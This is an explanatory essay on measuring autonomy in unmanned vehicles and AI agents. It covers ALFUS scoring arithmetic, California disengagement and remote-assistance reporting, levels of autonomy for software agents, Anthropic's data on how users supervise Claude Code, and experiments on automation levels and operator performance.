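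The mission column conflicts with the metrics behind it. One vehicle in busy traffic can have a complex mission under the metrics, but the table places single-vehicle tasks at levels 4 to 6 and requires a team for higher levels. Participants at the seventh workshop had already objected that several machines cooperating on a simple task may need less autonomy than one machine doing a complex task alone.

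Huang and colleagues left a blank column beside the summaries for users to define their own levels, so an assessor may calculate a score to one decimal place and then decide what it means.

### Three axes, one number

The sixth workshop considered two sets of scores for operator, environment and mission, in that order: (3, 4, 5) and (1, 7, 4), which both average 4. A vehicle with the first set needs a lot of direction and does a moderately complex job in moderately complex surroundings. A vehicle with the second needs almost constant direction but works in a much harder environment. NIST records that Kerry Pavek thought an executive would not mind the ambiguity of two such different vehicles having the same average.

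The average is only one of the available rules. Huang and colleagues discuss minimums and maximums, and an appendix contains a fourth method, which they present as a hypothesis. It converts each axis level into a smaller score (0 for level 0, 1 for levels 1 to 3, 2 for levels 4 to 6 and 3 for levels 7 to 9) and adds up the three results. They keep level 10 apart as an ultimate goal. The rules give these results:

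| Rule | (3, 4, 5) | (1, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Minimum | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 5 | 7 |
| Additive table | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |

The two vehicles tie when their scores are averaged. The one that needs less direction ranks higher under the minimum rule, and the one in harder surroundings ranks higher under the other two rules. A programme that chose its rule after seeing the scores could therefore choose which vehicle ranked higher.

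The minimum can be a better summary than the average when abilities depend on each other. Huang and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that scores low for perception but high for tactical behaviour. If the scores are 2 and 8, the average is 5, but the vehicle cannot take cover from something it has not detected, so 2 is the better guide. The minimum suits the three axes less well, because a vehicle doing a simple job can still be working without an operator.

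Huang and colleagues also mention a "weighted minimum" but don't define it. If the weights multiply the scores, as in their spreadsheet, giving a capability more weight can perversely stop it from affecting the result. Suppose perception scores 4 and tactical behaviour scores 6, so the minimum is 4. If a programme doubles perception's weight because it considers perception vital, the scores become 8 and 6, and the minimum rises to 6, the score for tactical behaviour.

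### Remote control on a hard mission

The choice of rule matters most for a vehicle that does nothing by itself. If an operator remotely controls a vehicle through a very complex mission in very difficult terrain, NIST records that the weighted minimum would put it at level 1, while an average would put it higher. The participants thought the higher level might be justified.

Three months later, the seventh workshop decided that it did not. Participants had reviewed the main existing scales and found that all of them started with remote control, so the workshop put every remotely controlled vehicle at the lowest level, whatever its mission or surroundings. In the formula, the weights for the other two axes become zero. Users can number this level 0 or 1, partly because some remotely controlled vehicles have safety features or a little control logic on board, and partly because developers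 might feel that getting the driver out of the vehicle was already a significant step towards autonomy.

The additive table in the 2007 appendix contradicts this decision. A remotely controlled vehicle gets 0 for human independence, but it can get 3 for a hard mission and 3 for hard terrain. Huang and colleagues list 3 + 3 + 0 as one way to reach level 6. In the summary table, a vehicle at level 6 for human independence needs its operator only 36% to 65% of the time.

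Setting the weights to zero only for remote control would create a different problem. A vehicle at level 9 for both mission and environment would have an overall level of 0 under remote control. If it did 5% of the work itself, it would reach level 1 for human independence, the other two axes would count again, and the average would be (1 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6.3. A set of slides from NIST lists "measurable levels with smooth transitions" among the characteristics of ALFUS, but this vehicle would jump six levels after a small change in its operator's work.

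### What an average assumes

Averaging ALFUS levels, like averaging ratings on the older lists, assumes that the steps between levels are equal. Averaging across axes also assumes that a step on one axis is worth the same as a step on another. Huang and colleagues state this assumption for their additive table, which gives every step on the three scales the same weight.

An average treats steps on the human independence axis as equal, even though their practical value differs greatly. Each middle band covers 29 percentage points of the operator's time. When the operator's share falls from 95% to 66%, the theoretical fan-out rises from 1.05 to 1.5, so one person can still run only one machine. When the share falls from 35% to 6%, fan-out rises from 2.9 to 16.7, so one person can in theory run sixteen machines instead of two.

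Comparisons between axes are even less certain. Huang and colleagues ask whether a designer could choose between vehicles with mission, environment and independence scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6), which all add up to 15. Nobody had shown how many extra levels of independence, if any, would make up for an easier task. For a buyer with a level 5 mission in a level 5 environment, only the (5, 5, 5) vehicle is suitable, because the second falls three levels short on mission and the third falls three levels short on environment.

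Averaging the scores can also hide a safety risk. Huang and colleagues propose that the risk of a mission rises with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the vehicle has, on any of the three axes. Suppose a mission requires (7, 7, 4) and the vehicle has (4, 5, 9). Both average 6, which hides that the vehicle is three levels short on mission complexity and two on the environment. Its extra independence does not make up for either shortfall, and may even let the vehicle get further into trouble before anyone notices.

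The choice of weights can reverse a ranking even if everyone agrees on the scores and on which metrics matter most. NIST lists several possible scales for weights from the sixth workshop, including 1, 2, 3 and 1, 5, 10. Suppose two vehicles have scores on three metrics of low, medium and high importance:

| Vehicle | Low | Medium | High | Average with weights 1, 2, 3 | Average with weights 1, 5, 10 |
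|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Wheeled | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The tracked vehicle ranks higher with one set of weights and the wheeled vehicle with the other. Participants at the sixth workshop wanted guidelines on weights and planned to study what happens when one metric is given too much weight, but the group had no guidelines by 2007.

### Why the group distrusted its own index

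Most of the group shared these doubts about a single number. Huang and colleagues called a single index over-simplified and greyed it out in their diagram of the framework's layers, but they still described how to calculate it, probably because some users wanted one. At the sixth workshop, Pavek argued that executives need a simple vocabulary, which could be based on "educated subjectivity", and that having to go through the metrics before discussing a system's level would discourage them. Pavek preferred one number but would accept three, or "one number plus three caveats".

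*Recent Developments in Intelligent Autonomy for VTOL UAVs* (Williams, 2005) reports that the American Helicopter Society's committee on uninhabited aircraft adopted the ALFUS metrics as a vector of three scores, for human interaction, mission complexity and environmental difficulty. Williams, the committee's outgoing chairman, then used the scores without averaging them. He fixed the environment at a clear day with clear airspace and no threats, and plotted mission complexity against the need for a human. The chart runs from a simple autopilot, through waypoint navigation with automatic take-off and landing, to several aircraft searching together, and its colours separate what had flown from what was planned or only simulated. Such a chart can show that a drone does more by itself in the same conditions, which an average would not show.

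Newman rejects partial levels. In his view, a person or system performs a task either autonomously or under supervision. This would simplify scoring, since each subtask would get a yes or a no. An assessor could then report that a drone performs six of its eight subtasks unsupervised. But the assessor would still have to decide how to divide the mission into subtasks, and the two supervised ones might be the most important.

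### Trials on military programmes

Participants at the seventh workshop heard about two attempts to use ALFUS on Army programmes. David Knichel applied the three axes to a planned team of decontamination robots to help refine the requirements for a new system, and used the levels to describe what he wanted. A robot at a middle level might know that it has to scan an object but not why, while one at a higher level would understand that the purpose is decontamination and plan the scanning and other tasks itself.

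Knichel concluded that ALFUS worked for his project. He compared it to a thumbnail sketch and found that it forced developers to think through their requirements, but he wanted clearer guidelines for the metrics and an automated way to enter data. His trial is good evidence that the axes are useful as a checklist. It couldn't show whether the scores are accurate, because the decontamination operations were still conceptual and could not be measured.

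The other attempt was the spreadsheet that does the averaging. Charles Bishop of Boeing, part of the contractor team for Future Combat Systems, designed it with one sheet for each axis and a summary. Chirag Tasker of SAIC presented it, using the programme's Autonomous Navigation System as the example. He showed how an evaluator would break autonomous driving into layers of subtasks and score each one, and the spreadsheet would then calculate the composite scores.

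The contractors asked for more specific guidelines on weights and scoring, and for a decomposition method that was as standard as possible, since a task could be broken down in many ways. They had a commercial interest in these rules. NIST records that Bishop hoped the tool would help explain why the navigation system had achieved the level of autonomy in its contract. A contractor who can choose the subtasks and weights has much control over that explanation. By 2007 the group had paused updates to the tool until its members could agree on the metrics.

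Bob Smith's team at the Air Force Research Laboratory tried the metrics on drones operating around an airfield. They found that the drones might have to collaborate very closely but had few decisions to make, because their plans were mostly sequential. Averaging a high collaboration score with a low decision score would suggest a moderately complex mission and wouldn't show a designer where the difficulty lies.

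The Idaho National Laboratory used ALFUS ratings as an extra measure in a 2005 field test of a robot that finds and marks landmines. Its researchers treated a higher average across the three axes as a sign of greater autonomous performance. The robot marked 124 of 131 buried mines, in less than six minutes on average. The seven it missed matter far more to a soldier about to walk down the road than its average rating does.

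### Eight ground vehicles

George McWilliams and colleagues at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas produced the broadest set of published ratings, scoring eight ground vehicles in 2007. Some carried people and so were not strictly unmanned, but all could drive or at least steer themselves. The last two columns are calculated from the team's scores.

| Vehicle | Mission | Environment | Human independence | Average | Minimum |
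|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavLab 5, a minivan that crossed the United States | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.7 | 4 |
| ARGO, a car that toured Italy | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Houston Metro automated bus | 5 | 3 | 10 | 6.0 | 3 |
| CyberCar, an urban shuttle | 6 | 5 | 10 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Spirit, a Mars rover | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| Demo III, an Army scout vehicle | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | 6 |
| Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
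| Stanley, winner of a 2005 desert race | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 | 4 |

Averaging the scores ties the CyberCar, which kept to private land and restricted lanes, with Crusher, which drove fast over rugged terrain. Taking the minimum puts Crusher first and the CyberCar fourth. The Mars rover and the Italian car have the same average, though they have little else in common. The separate scores are much more informative. Human independence averages 8.25 across the eight vehicles, while mission complexity averages only 5.25. McWilliams and colleagues thought the high independence most likely resulted from simple missions and environments.

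They also noticed that the three scores add up to nearly the same total for every vehicle, between 17 and 21, and inferred that a challenge on one axis usually requires simplification on another. This is plausible, since an engineer with a limited budget cannot improve everything at once. But the raters may have produced the pattern themselves. They found it very hard to distinguish the axes, especially mission and environment. If they had a general impression of how advanced each vehicle was, they might have unintentionally given it a similar total. They had also chosen vehicles that represented the best of their time, which makes similar totals more likely.

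The individual scores are debatable too. The team gave NavLab 5, a minivan, a 6. It steered itself for 98.2% of its 3,000-mile trip, but people worked the throttle and brake. It would be close to level 10 if only the steering counted, because people were needed for less than 2% of the trip, but close to 0 if the pedals counted too, because a human was controlling it the whole way.

Stanley got a 10 because it finished a 132-mile course in just under seven hours without help, apart from two occasions when officials paused it. But the organisers had supplied the route, so Stanley only had to find drivable ground along it. It would rate as much less independent if the level were based on how much of the planning humans did.

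McWilliams and colleagues called their ratings subjective and offered them only as illustrations. They placed each vehicle directly in the summary table without decomposing its mission, because the metrics had changed since the contractors wrote the spreadsheet, so their work tested the table but not the four-step procedure.

### Whether raters agree

Participants in the sixth workshop wanted different people who applied the process to get comparable results. None of these trials tested whether they would. Knichel, the Future Combat Systems contractors, Smith's team, the Idaho researchers and McWilliams's team all worked on different machines, and none compared their scores with an independent group's scores for the same machine. Huang and colleagues also did not settle how much a small change in the scores would change the final level.

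Independent raters would probably not have agreed closely, because ALFUS did not specify the subtasks, the weights, how to convert each metric or how to combine the results. They might have agreed more often on the broad bands than on exact levels, particularly for extreme cases such as remote control. But a contract that specifies level 7 depends on the boundary between 6 and 7, and splitting the driving into subtasks differently was enough to move the scout vehicle across that boundary.

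RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels*, a course page on methods of measuring autonomy, describes ALFUS as a model for combining test metrics, not a test. The drawbacks it lists include subjective scoring and the lack of a standard way to decompose tasks or a method for integrating the metrics into levels. Phillip Durst and Wendell Gray reviewed the same methods for the US Army in 2014. In the abstract of a separate paper that year, they and other researchers wrote that the field had not validated and adopted any one measure of autonomy or autonomous performance.

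### Rating the machine apart from its mission

Durst and Gray's alternative, the single score from component tests, began with ground vehicles. In *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level of Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011) called the score non-contextual autonomous potential. The score runs from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous.

This avoids several of the problems with ALFUS. Assessors do not have to decompose a mission or decide whether an ambush belongs to the mission or the environment, and two laboratories with the same test equipment are more likely to get the same result. But the method still combines several tests into one number, so someone has to decide how much a good planner compensates for poor sensors, which is the same problem as averaging perception with tactical behaviour.

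Mission performance potential, added in 2014, estimates the best performance a system could achieve on a particular mission at a given level of autonomy, according to RoboticLab. It is based on the assumptions that more autonomy does not always improve performance and can reduce it, and that the same system can do well on one mission and badly on another.

A vehicle that drives itself into a river and one that drives itself across the bridge can then have the same level of autonomy but different performance. Durst and colleagues contrast their prediction with measures that score a single run of a scenario afterward. They could check their prediction, as they did with their target-tracking drone, whereas an ALFUS average doesn't predict anything specific enough to check this way.

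### ALFUS in recent work

Engineers have recently borrowed the ideas of ALFUS more readily than its arithmetic. For example, Baker and Phillips did not use its weights or averages in their 2025 levels for satellites. A RoboticLab course page still recommends ALFUS as a general but useful model for describing unmanned systems.

Testers at the fourth workshop asked how to check that a machine meets level N, and that problem has also outlasted the framework. According to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024), designers can specify a level during development, but operators and observers cannot measure it in the field, where the machine may act with more or less autonomy than its designers intended. The paper therefore tries to predict the level from observed behaviour. Most of the ALFUS trials instead used plans, designs or published descriptions, which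 may not match how a vehicle behaves once it is running.

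## Intervention counts from driverless cars and software agents

Since the ALFUS trials, companies have counted operators' actions in the field on a larger scale than the ALFUS group could. California has collected reports covering millions of miles of self-driving car tests a year, and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has studied how people supervise its software agents.

### Disengagements in California

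Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes a disengagement as the safety driver taking control because of "a technology failure or other concern". The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* for a change to the rule explains that the old version covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a kerb counts the same as one who takes over outside a school because company policy requires it.

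The driver decides whether to take over, often in a second or two and without knowing what the car would have done next. The company then decides which takeovers to report. The robotics site Robohub, in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

The choice of route and the instructions given to drivers also affect the figure, even if the car is equally good in each test. Suppose a driver has to take over once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in cities. If the company tests the car for 90,000 miles on motorways and 10,000 in cities, drivers take over 9 + 20 = 29 times, or once every 3,448 miles. If it splits the same 100,000 miles evenly, they take over 5 + 100 = 105 times, or once every 952 miles. If it also tells them to take over at roadworks, and they pass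 100 of them, they take over 205 times, or once every 488 miles.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads between December 2024 and November 2025. They had driven 4,498,066 the year before, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and more than 9 million the year before that. The department did not include a total for disengagements when it announced the latest mileage, and it warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

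Comparing one company's figures across years is safer, but the results are still hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes the robotaxi service Nuro is launching with Uber, published Nuro's figures from the department's data. In 2024 Nuro's cars drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, or one every 2,044 miles. In 2025 they drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles. These counts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the change. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful.

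The reports also leave out cars that run under a deployment permit, which allows a company to put them into regular service. When a company puts its most reliable cars into regular service on the streets it knows best, its count no longer includes that driving. The remaining tests, of new models in unfamiliar places, could make its figure worse even as its business succeeds.

California has now dropped the count. The department proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some provisions applied at once and others follow in stages, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Under the new rules, a company reports a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation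 that stops the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies also report crashes, hard braking and driverless cars that become immobilised.

The department concluded that disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and people who commented on the draft had complained that companies had to report routine deactivations. A count of system failures is probably better evidence of faults, but it is a worse measure of independence, because a driver who takes over at a confusing junction has still done some of the car's work even if nothing has malfunctioned. A company's count could also fall sharply in its first year under the new rules without any change to its cars.

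### Remote assistance

A car with nobody at the wheel can still get help from people in an office. SAE's J3016 distinguishes between a remote driver, who drives the car from somewhere else, and a remote assistant, who gives it information or advice while the car's software drives. California's new rules use both definitions.

On 3 February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how many remote-help sessions their vehicles have per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions a human changed the vehicle's plan. At a Senate hearing the next day, the robotaxi company Waymo disclosed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that none of the seven companies would say how often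 their vehicles get help.

The companies gave various reasons for withholding the figures. The truck company Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that such figures could mislead because companies have no standard way of measuring them, and Waymo called them trade secrets. The engineering professor Missy Cummings, quoted in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, said companies withhold the figures because they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". May Mobility is right that the figures are not comparable between companies, but a company could still publish its own figure every year with the definition it used.

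Waymo disclosed the most about its staff. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each week drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. That is 43 vehicles per assistant, but some vehicles are always parked or charging, so the mileage gives a better estimate. At an assumed average speed of 20 miles per hour, 4 million miles take 200,000 hours. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, so remote assistance can take up at most 11,760/200,000, or about 6%, of the driving time. That is on the border between ALFUS levels 9 and 10 and equivalent to a fan-out of 17.

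The real share is probably lower, because the assistants spend some of their time waiting for requests, and some assistants deal with collisions and the police. But the number of assistants doesn't show how often the cars request help. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working nonstop could answer about 1.4 million a week, or 3.5 per ride. Waymo might also employ 70 people to answer far fewer requests, so that no car has to wait.

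Waymo also claims in its letter to Markey that requests per mile have fallen "materially", without giving a figure, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Suppose the cars make 1,000 requests, the software resolves 900, and assistants answer the other 100, with 40 of those answers changing a car's path. The number of interventions could then be 1,000, 100 or 40. It could be lower still in Huang's narrow sense, which covers only help that a task could not be completed without.

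Motional, another robotaxi company, reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional presents the change as progress, which is plausible, but only the number of interactions per mile would confirm it, because the percentage alone doesn't show whether obstacle interactions fell or other interactions rose. If 90 of every 100 interactions were about obstacles and better software eliminated nearly all of those, about 11 would remain. But the share would also fall to 6% if the 90 obstacle interactions continued and other interactions rose from 10 to 1,410.

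The companies were more open about what their assistants are allowed to do:

| Company | Where the assistants work | The most they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give a truck information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest or approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
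| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Suggest a path, or move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path |

Tesla's operators may take control only at 2 mph or less, and only after everything else has failed. Waymo reserves its 2 mph tool for specially trained staff in the United States and had used it only in training. Signal delay matters most during remote driving, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. Waymo gave a median delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Tesla, whose operators can drive at the highest speed, gave no figure.

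All seven companies said that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Sheridan's list has no level for this kind of veto, only one at which the human can veto the machine's decision. The software does not always reject bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A count of interventions would not distinguish that answer from a helpful one.

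Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate, and his office said he was working on a bill to restrict the use of remote operators. Representative Carter separately asked the Transportation Department to investigate Waymo's operators in the Philippines, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from February 2026, would create a national framework for autonomous vehicles. Representative Kevin Mullin objected that it would require little beyond the collision data the road safety agency already collects, according to Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*.

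In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California's DMV describes licensing and training standards for remote drivers and assistants. But none of the new reporting measures it listed in February 2026 counts requests for advice.

### Software agents and the user's role

A software agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. It is not an unmanned system unless it acts on the physical world, but its designers also have to decide how much to leave to a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. This is close to the human independence axis of ALFUS. They name each level after the user's role, and illustrate all five with the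 same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| Level | The user's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's preferences, and the user can request changes but may not be able to take over |
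| 4 | Approver | The agent makes the choices and contacts the user only for things like passwords and sign-offs |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its logs or shut it off |

Because the model and its tools stay the same throughout, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to ask before every action, while a program that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

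The role names are easier to understand than bare numbers, but the same name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and helps only when a human asks. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant, at level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses their five levels and recommends stricter governance for higher ones.

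Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything. An agent whose user always clicks "yes" is still level 4 by design, but in practice the user is little more than an observer. They also argue that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so on its own.

A proposed "assisted evaluation" would find the level of an existing agent. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is at level 5 if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise a user helps as an approver, then as a consultant, and so on until the agent passes. The result depends on the threshold. An agent that scores 85% alone and 92% with approvals is at level 5 if the threshold is 80%, but at level 4 if it is 90%. The result also depends on the agent's capability, since a better model needs less help to pass and so gets a higher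 level, even if the designers have not changed the user's role.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use AI agents, mostly Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. This measure resembles neglect time, except that it also ends when the work is done.

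The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger jobs. The later fall may have come from a more varied mix of users, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

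Like intervention time for the bridge drone, turn length wrongly gives slower machines better scores. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If that mode cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes, the agent would be just as independent.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Both became more common with experience:

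| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20%, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |

Whether experienced users intervene more or less therefore depends on what counts as an intervention. Suppose every turn involves ten actions, and users approve each one by hand unless they have turned on automatic approval. In 100 turns, new users would give 800 approvals and interrupt 5 times, a total of 805 interventions. Experienced users would give 600 approvals and interrupt 9 times, a total of 609. Experienced users would then intervene 24% less if approvals count, but 80% more if only interruptions do.

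Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data do not show whether people were watching. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

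Many interruptions also had little to do with mistakes. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, and the most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally. In these last two groups, the agent may have been working well, as a test car may be during a routine takeover.

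Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

The best evidence that interventions fall because the machine has improved comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less careful supervision alone should not have raised the success rate. However, that rate is based on Claude's own classification of which tasks succeeded, and the staff had four more months of practice at giving it instructions.

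Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. If people intervened only when the machine needed help, the complex tasks should have had more involvement. Anthropic's explanation is that people cannot practically approve every step of a long job, and that complex jobs may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

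### Why interventions fall

Interventions can fall because the machine has improved, the task has become easier, the user trusts the machine more, or someone has changed the definition. Suppose a car's operator intervenes 8 times in 1,000 miles one year and 4 times the next:

| Year | Errors the car makes | Errors the operator corrects | Errors the operator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 8 | 2 |
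| Second year, with a better car | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Second year, with a more trusting operator | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Interventions halve in both versions of the second year, but the operator misses one error in the first version and six in the second. To tell the two versions apart, someone has to check a random sample of the periods when nobody intervened for uncorrected errors. Cummings and Mitchell found the unnoticed problems in their drone experiment in a similar way. For a software agent, a reviewer could check a sample of the actions that users approved automatically.

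A company can test whether the machine itself has improved by running the old and new software on the same recorded situations or the same set of tasks. To learn how the change affects interventions, it can also assign the two versions to operators at random, without telling them which one they have. The operators would then start with the same trust in both versions, and any difference in interventions would come from the software.

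To tell whether a machine had an easier task, evaluators need a record of where it worked. For cars, the record would give miles by road type, weather and time of day, and for agents, the number of tasks by type and difficulty. The test car whose disengagements rose from 29 to 105 would still need its driver once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 in cities, so separate rates for each road type would show that only the routes had changed.

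A changed definition is easiest to detect if the company logs every request, answer, approval and takeover, with the time and the reason. Anyone with the log can then apply both definitions to the same period. If companies in California reported both disengagements and system failures for one year, readers could compare the old figures with the new ones.

Anthropic has much of this information for Claude Code because it can follow a session from start to finish, but it says it cannot measure each cause of longer turns separately. Outsiders know much less about driverless cars. California's new rules require companies to report mileage in regular service as well as in testing, so analysts will be able to calculate miles driven per immobilisation. Calculating miles per request for help would require figures that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

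## How operators perform when the machine does more

Designers usually expect each step up a scale to reduce the operator's work, and fan-out estimates depend on the operator being able to spend the freed time on another machine. On Sheridan's list, the drone that has to land early because of a headwind might move from level 4, where it recommends a playing field, to level 6, where it flies there unless the operator objects within twenty seconds. Ordinary landings may improve. The operator no longer flies the approach, but now has a deadline for checking the drone's choice. If the drone picks a field full of children, the result depends on whether the operator is still paying attention.

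Experimenters separately measure routine performance, workload, and performance when the automation fails. Many also measure situation awareness, which is how well the operator knows what is going on.

### Eighteen experiments

Earlier research had mostly treated automation as all or nothing. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested intermediate levels in a control task with changing conditions. Researchers hoped these levels would keep operators involved and so make them better able to take over. Routine performance tended to improve as the level of automation rose (rank correlation 0.64), but performance after a failure showed almost no steady trend (0.03).

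Those two figures come from a later meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Its researchers defend it in a 2020 reply to critics (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation). The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of levels in an experiment. Leaving ties aside, it is:

tau = (pairs where the higher level scored higher − pairs where it scored lower) / all pairs

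Three levels make three pairs. If performance improves from the lowest level to the middle one, then slips at the highest but stays above where it started, tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. These are the averages across the experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
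| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people worse at taking over from the machine. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The effect on workload was borderline. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change consistently in four.

Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so an aid that halves errors can get the same score as one that cuts them by 5 percent. The meta-analysis also treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, so a small experiment could score zero even if the automation had a real effect.

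The harm seemed greatest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, the boundary between the second and third of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages. A plausible reason is that an operator who learns from the drone how far it can fly still has to study the map and pick a landing site, while one who is given a landing site may never look at the map. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was about −0.9, but only two of the six measured this, so the average is weak evidence despite its size.

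*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in simulated flight. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under either level of automation, but pilots responded faster in a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

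### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures using a computerised guide, which had a manual version and three with higher degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

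The strongest objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the simulation tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve failed to close while the computerised guide kept working, and a crew in that situation might well benefit from more assistance. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the guide itself to stop working or recommend a wrong step.

They also dispute the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important different readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference after the failure. The crews' own ratings of how far they were "out of the loop" did follow the predicted trend.

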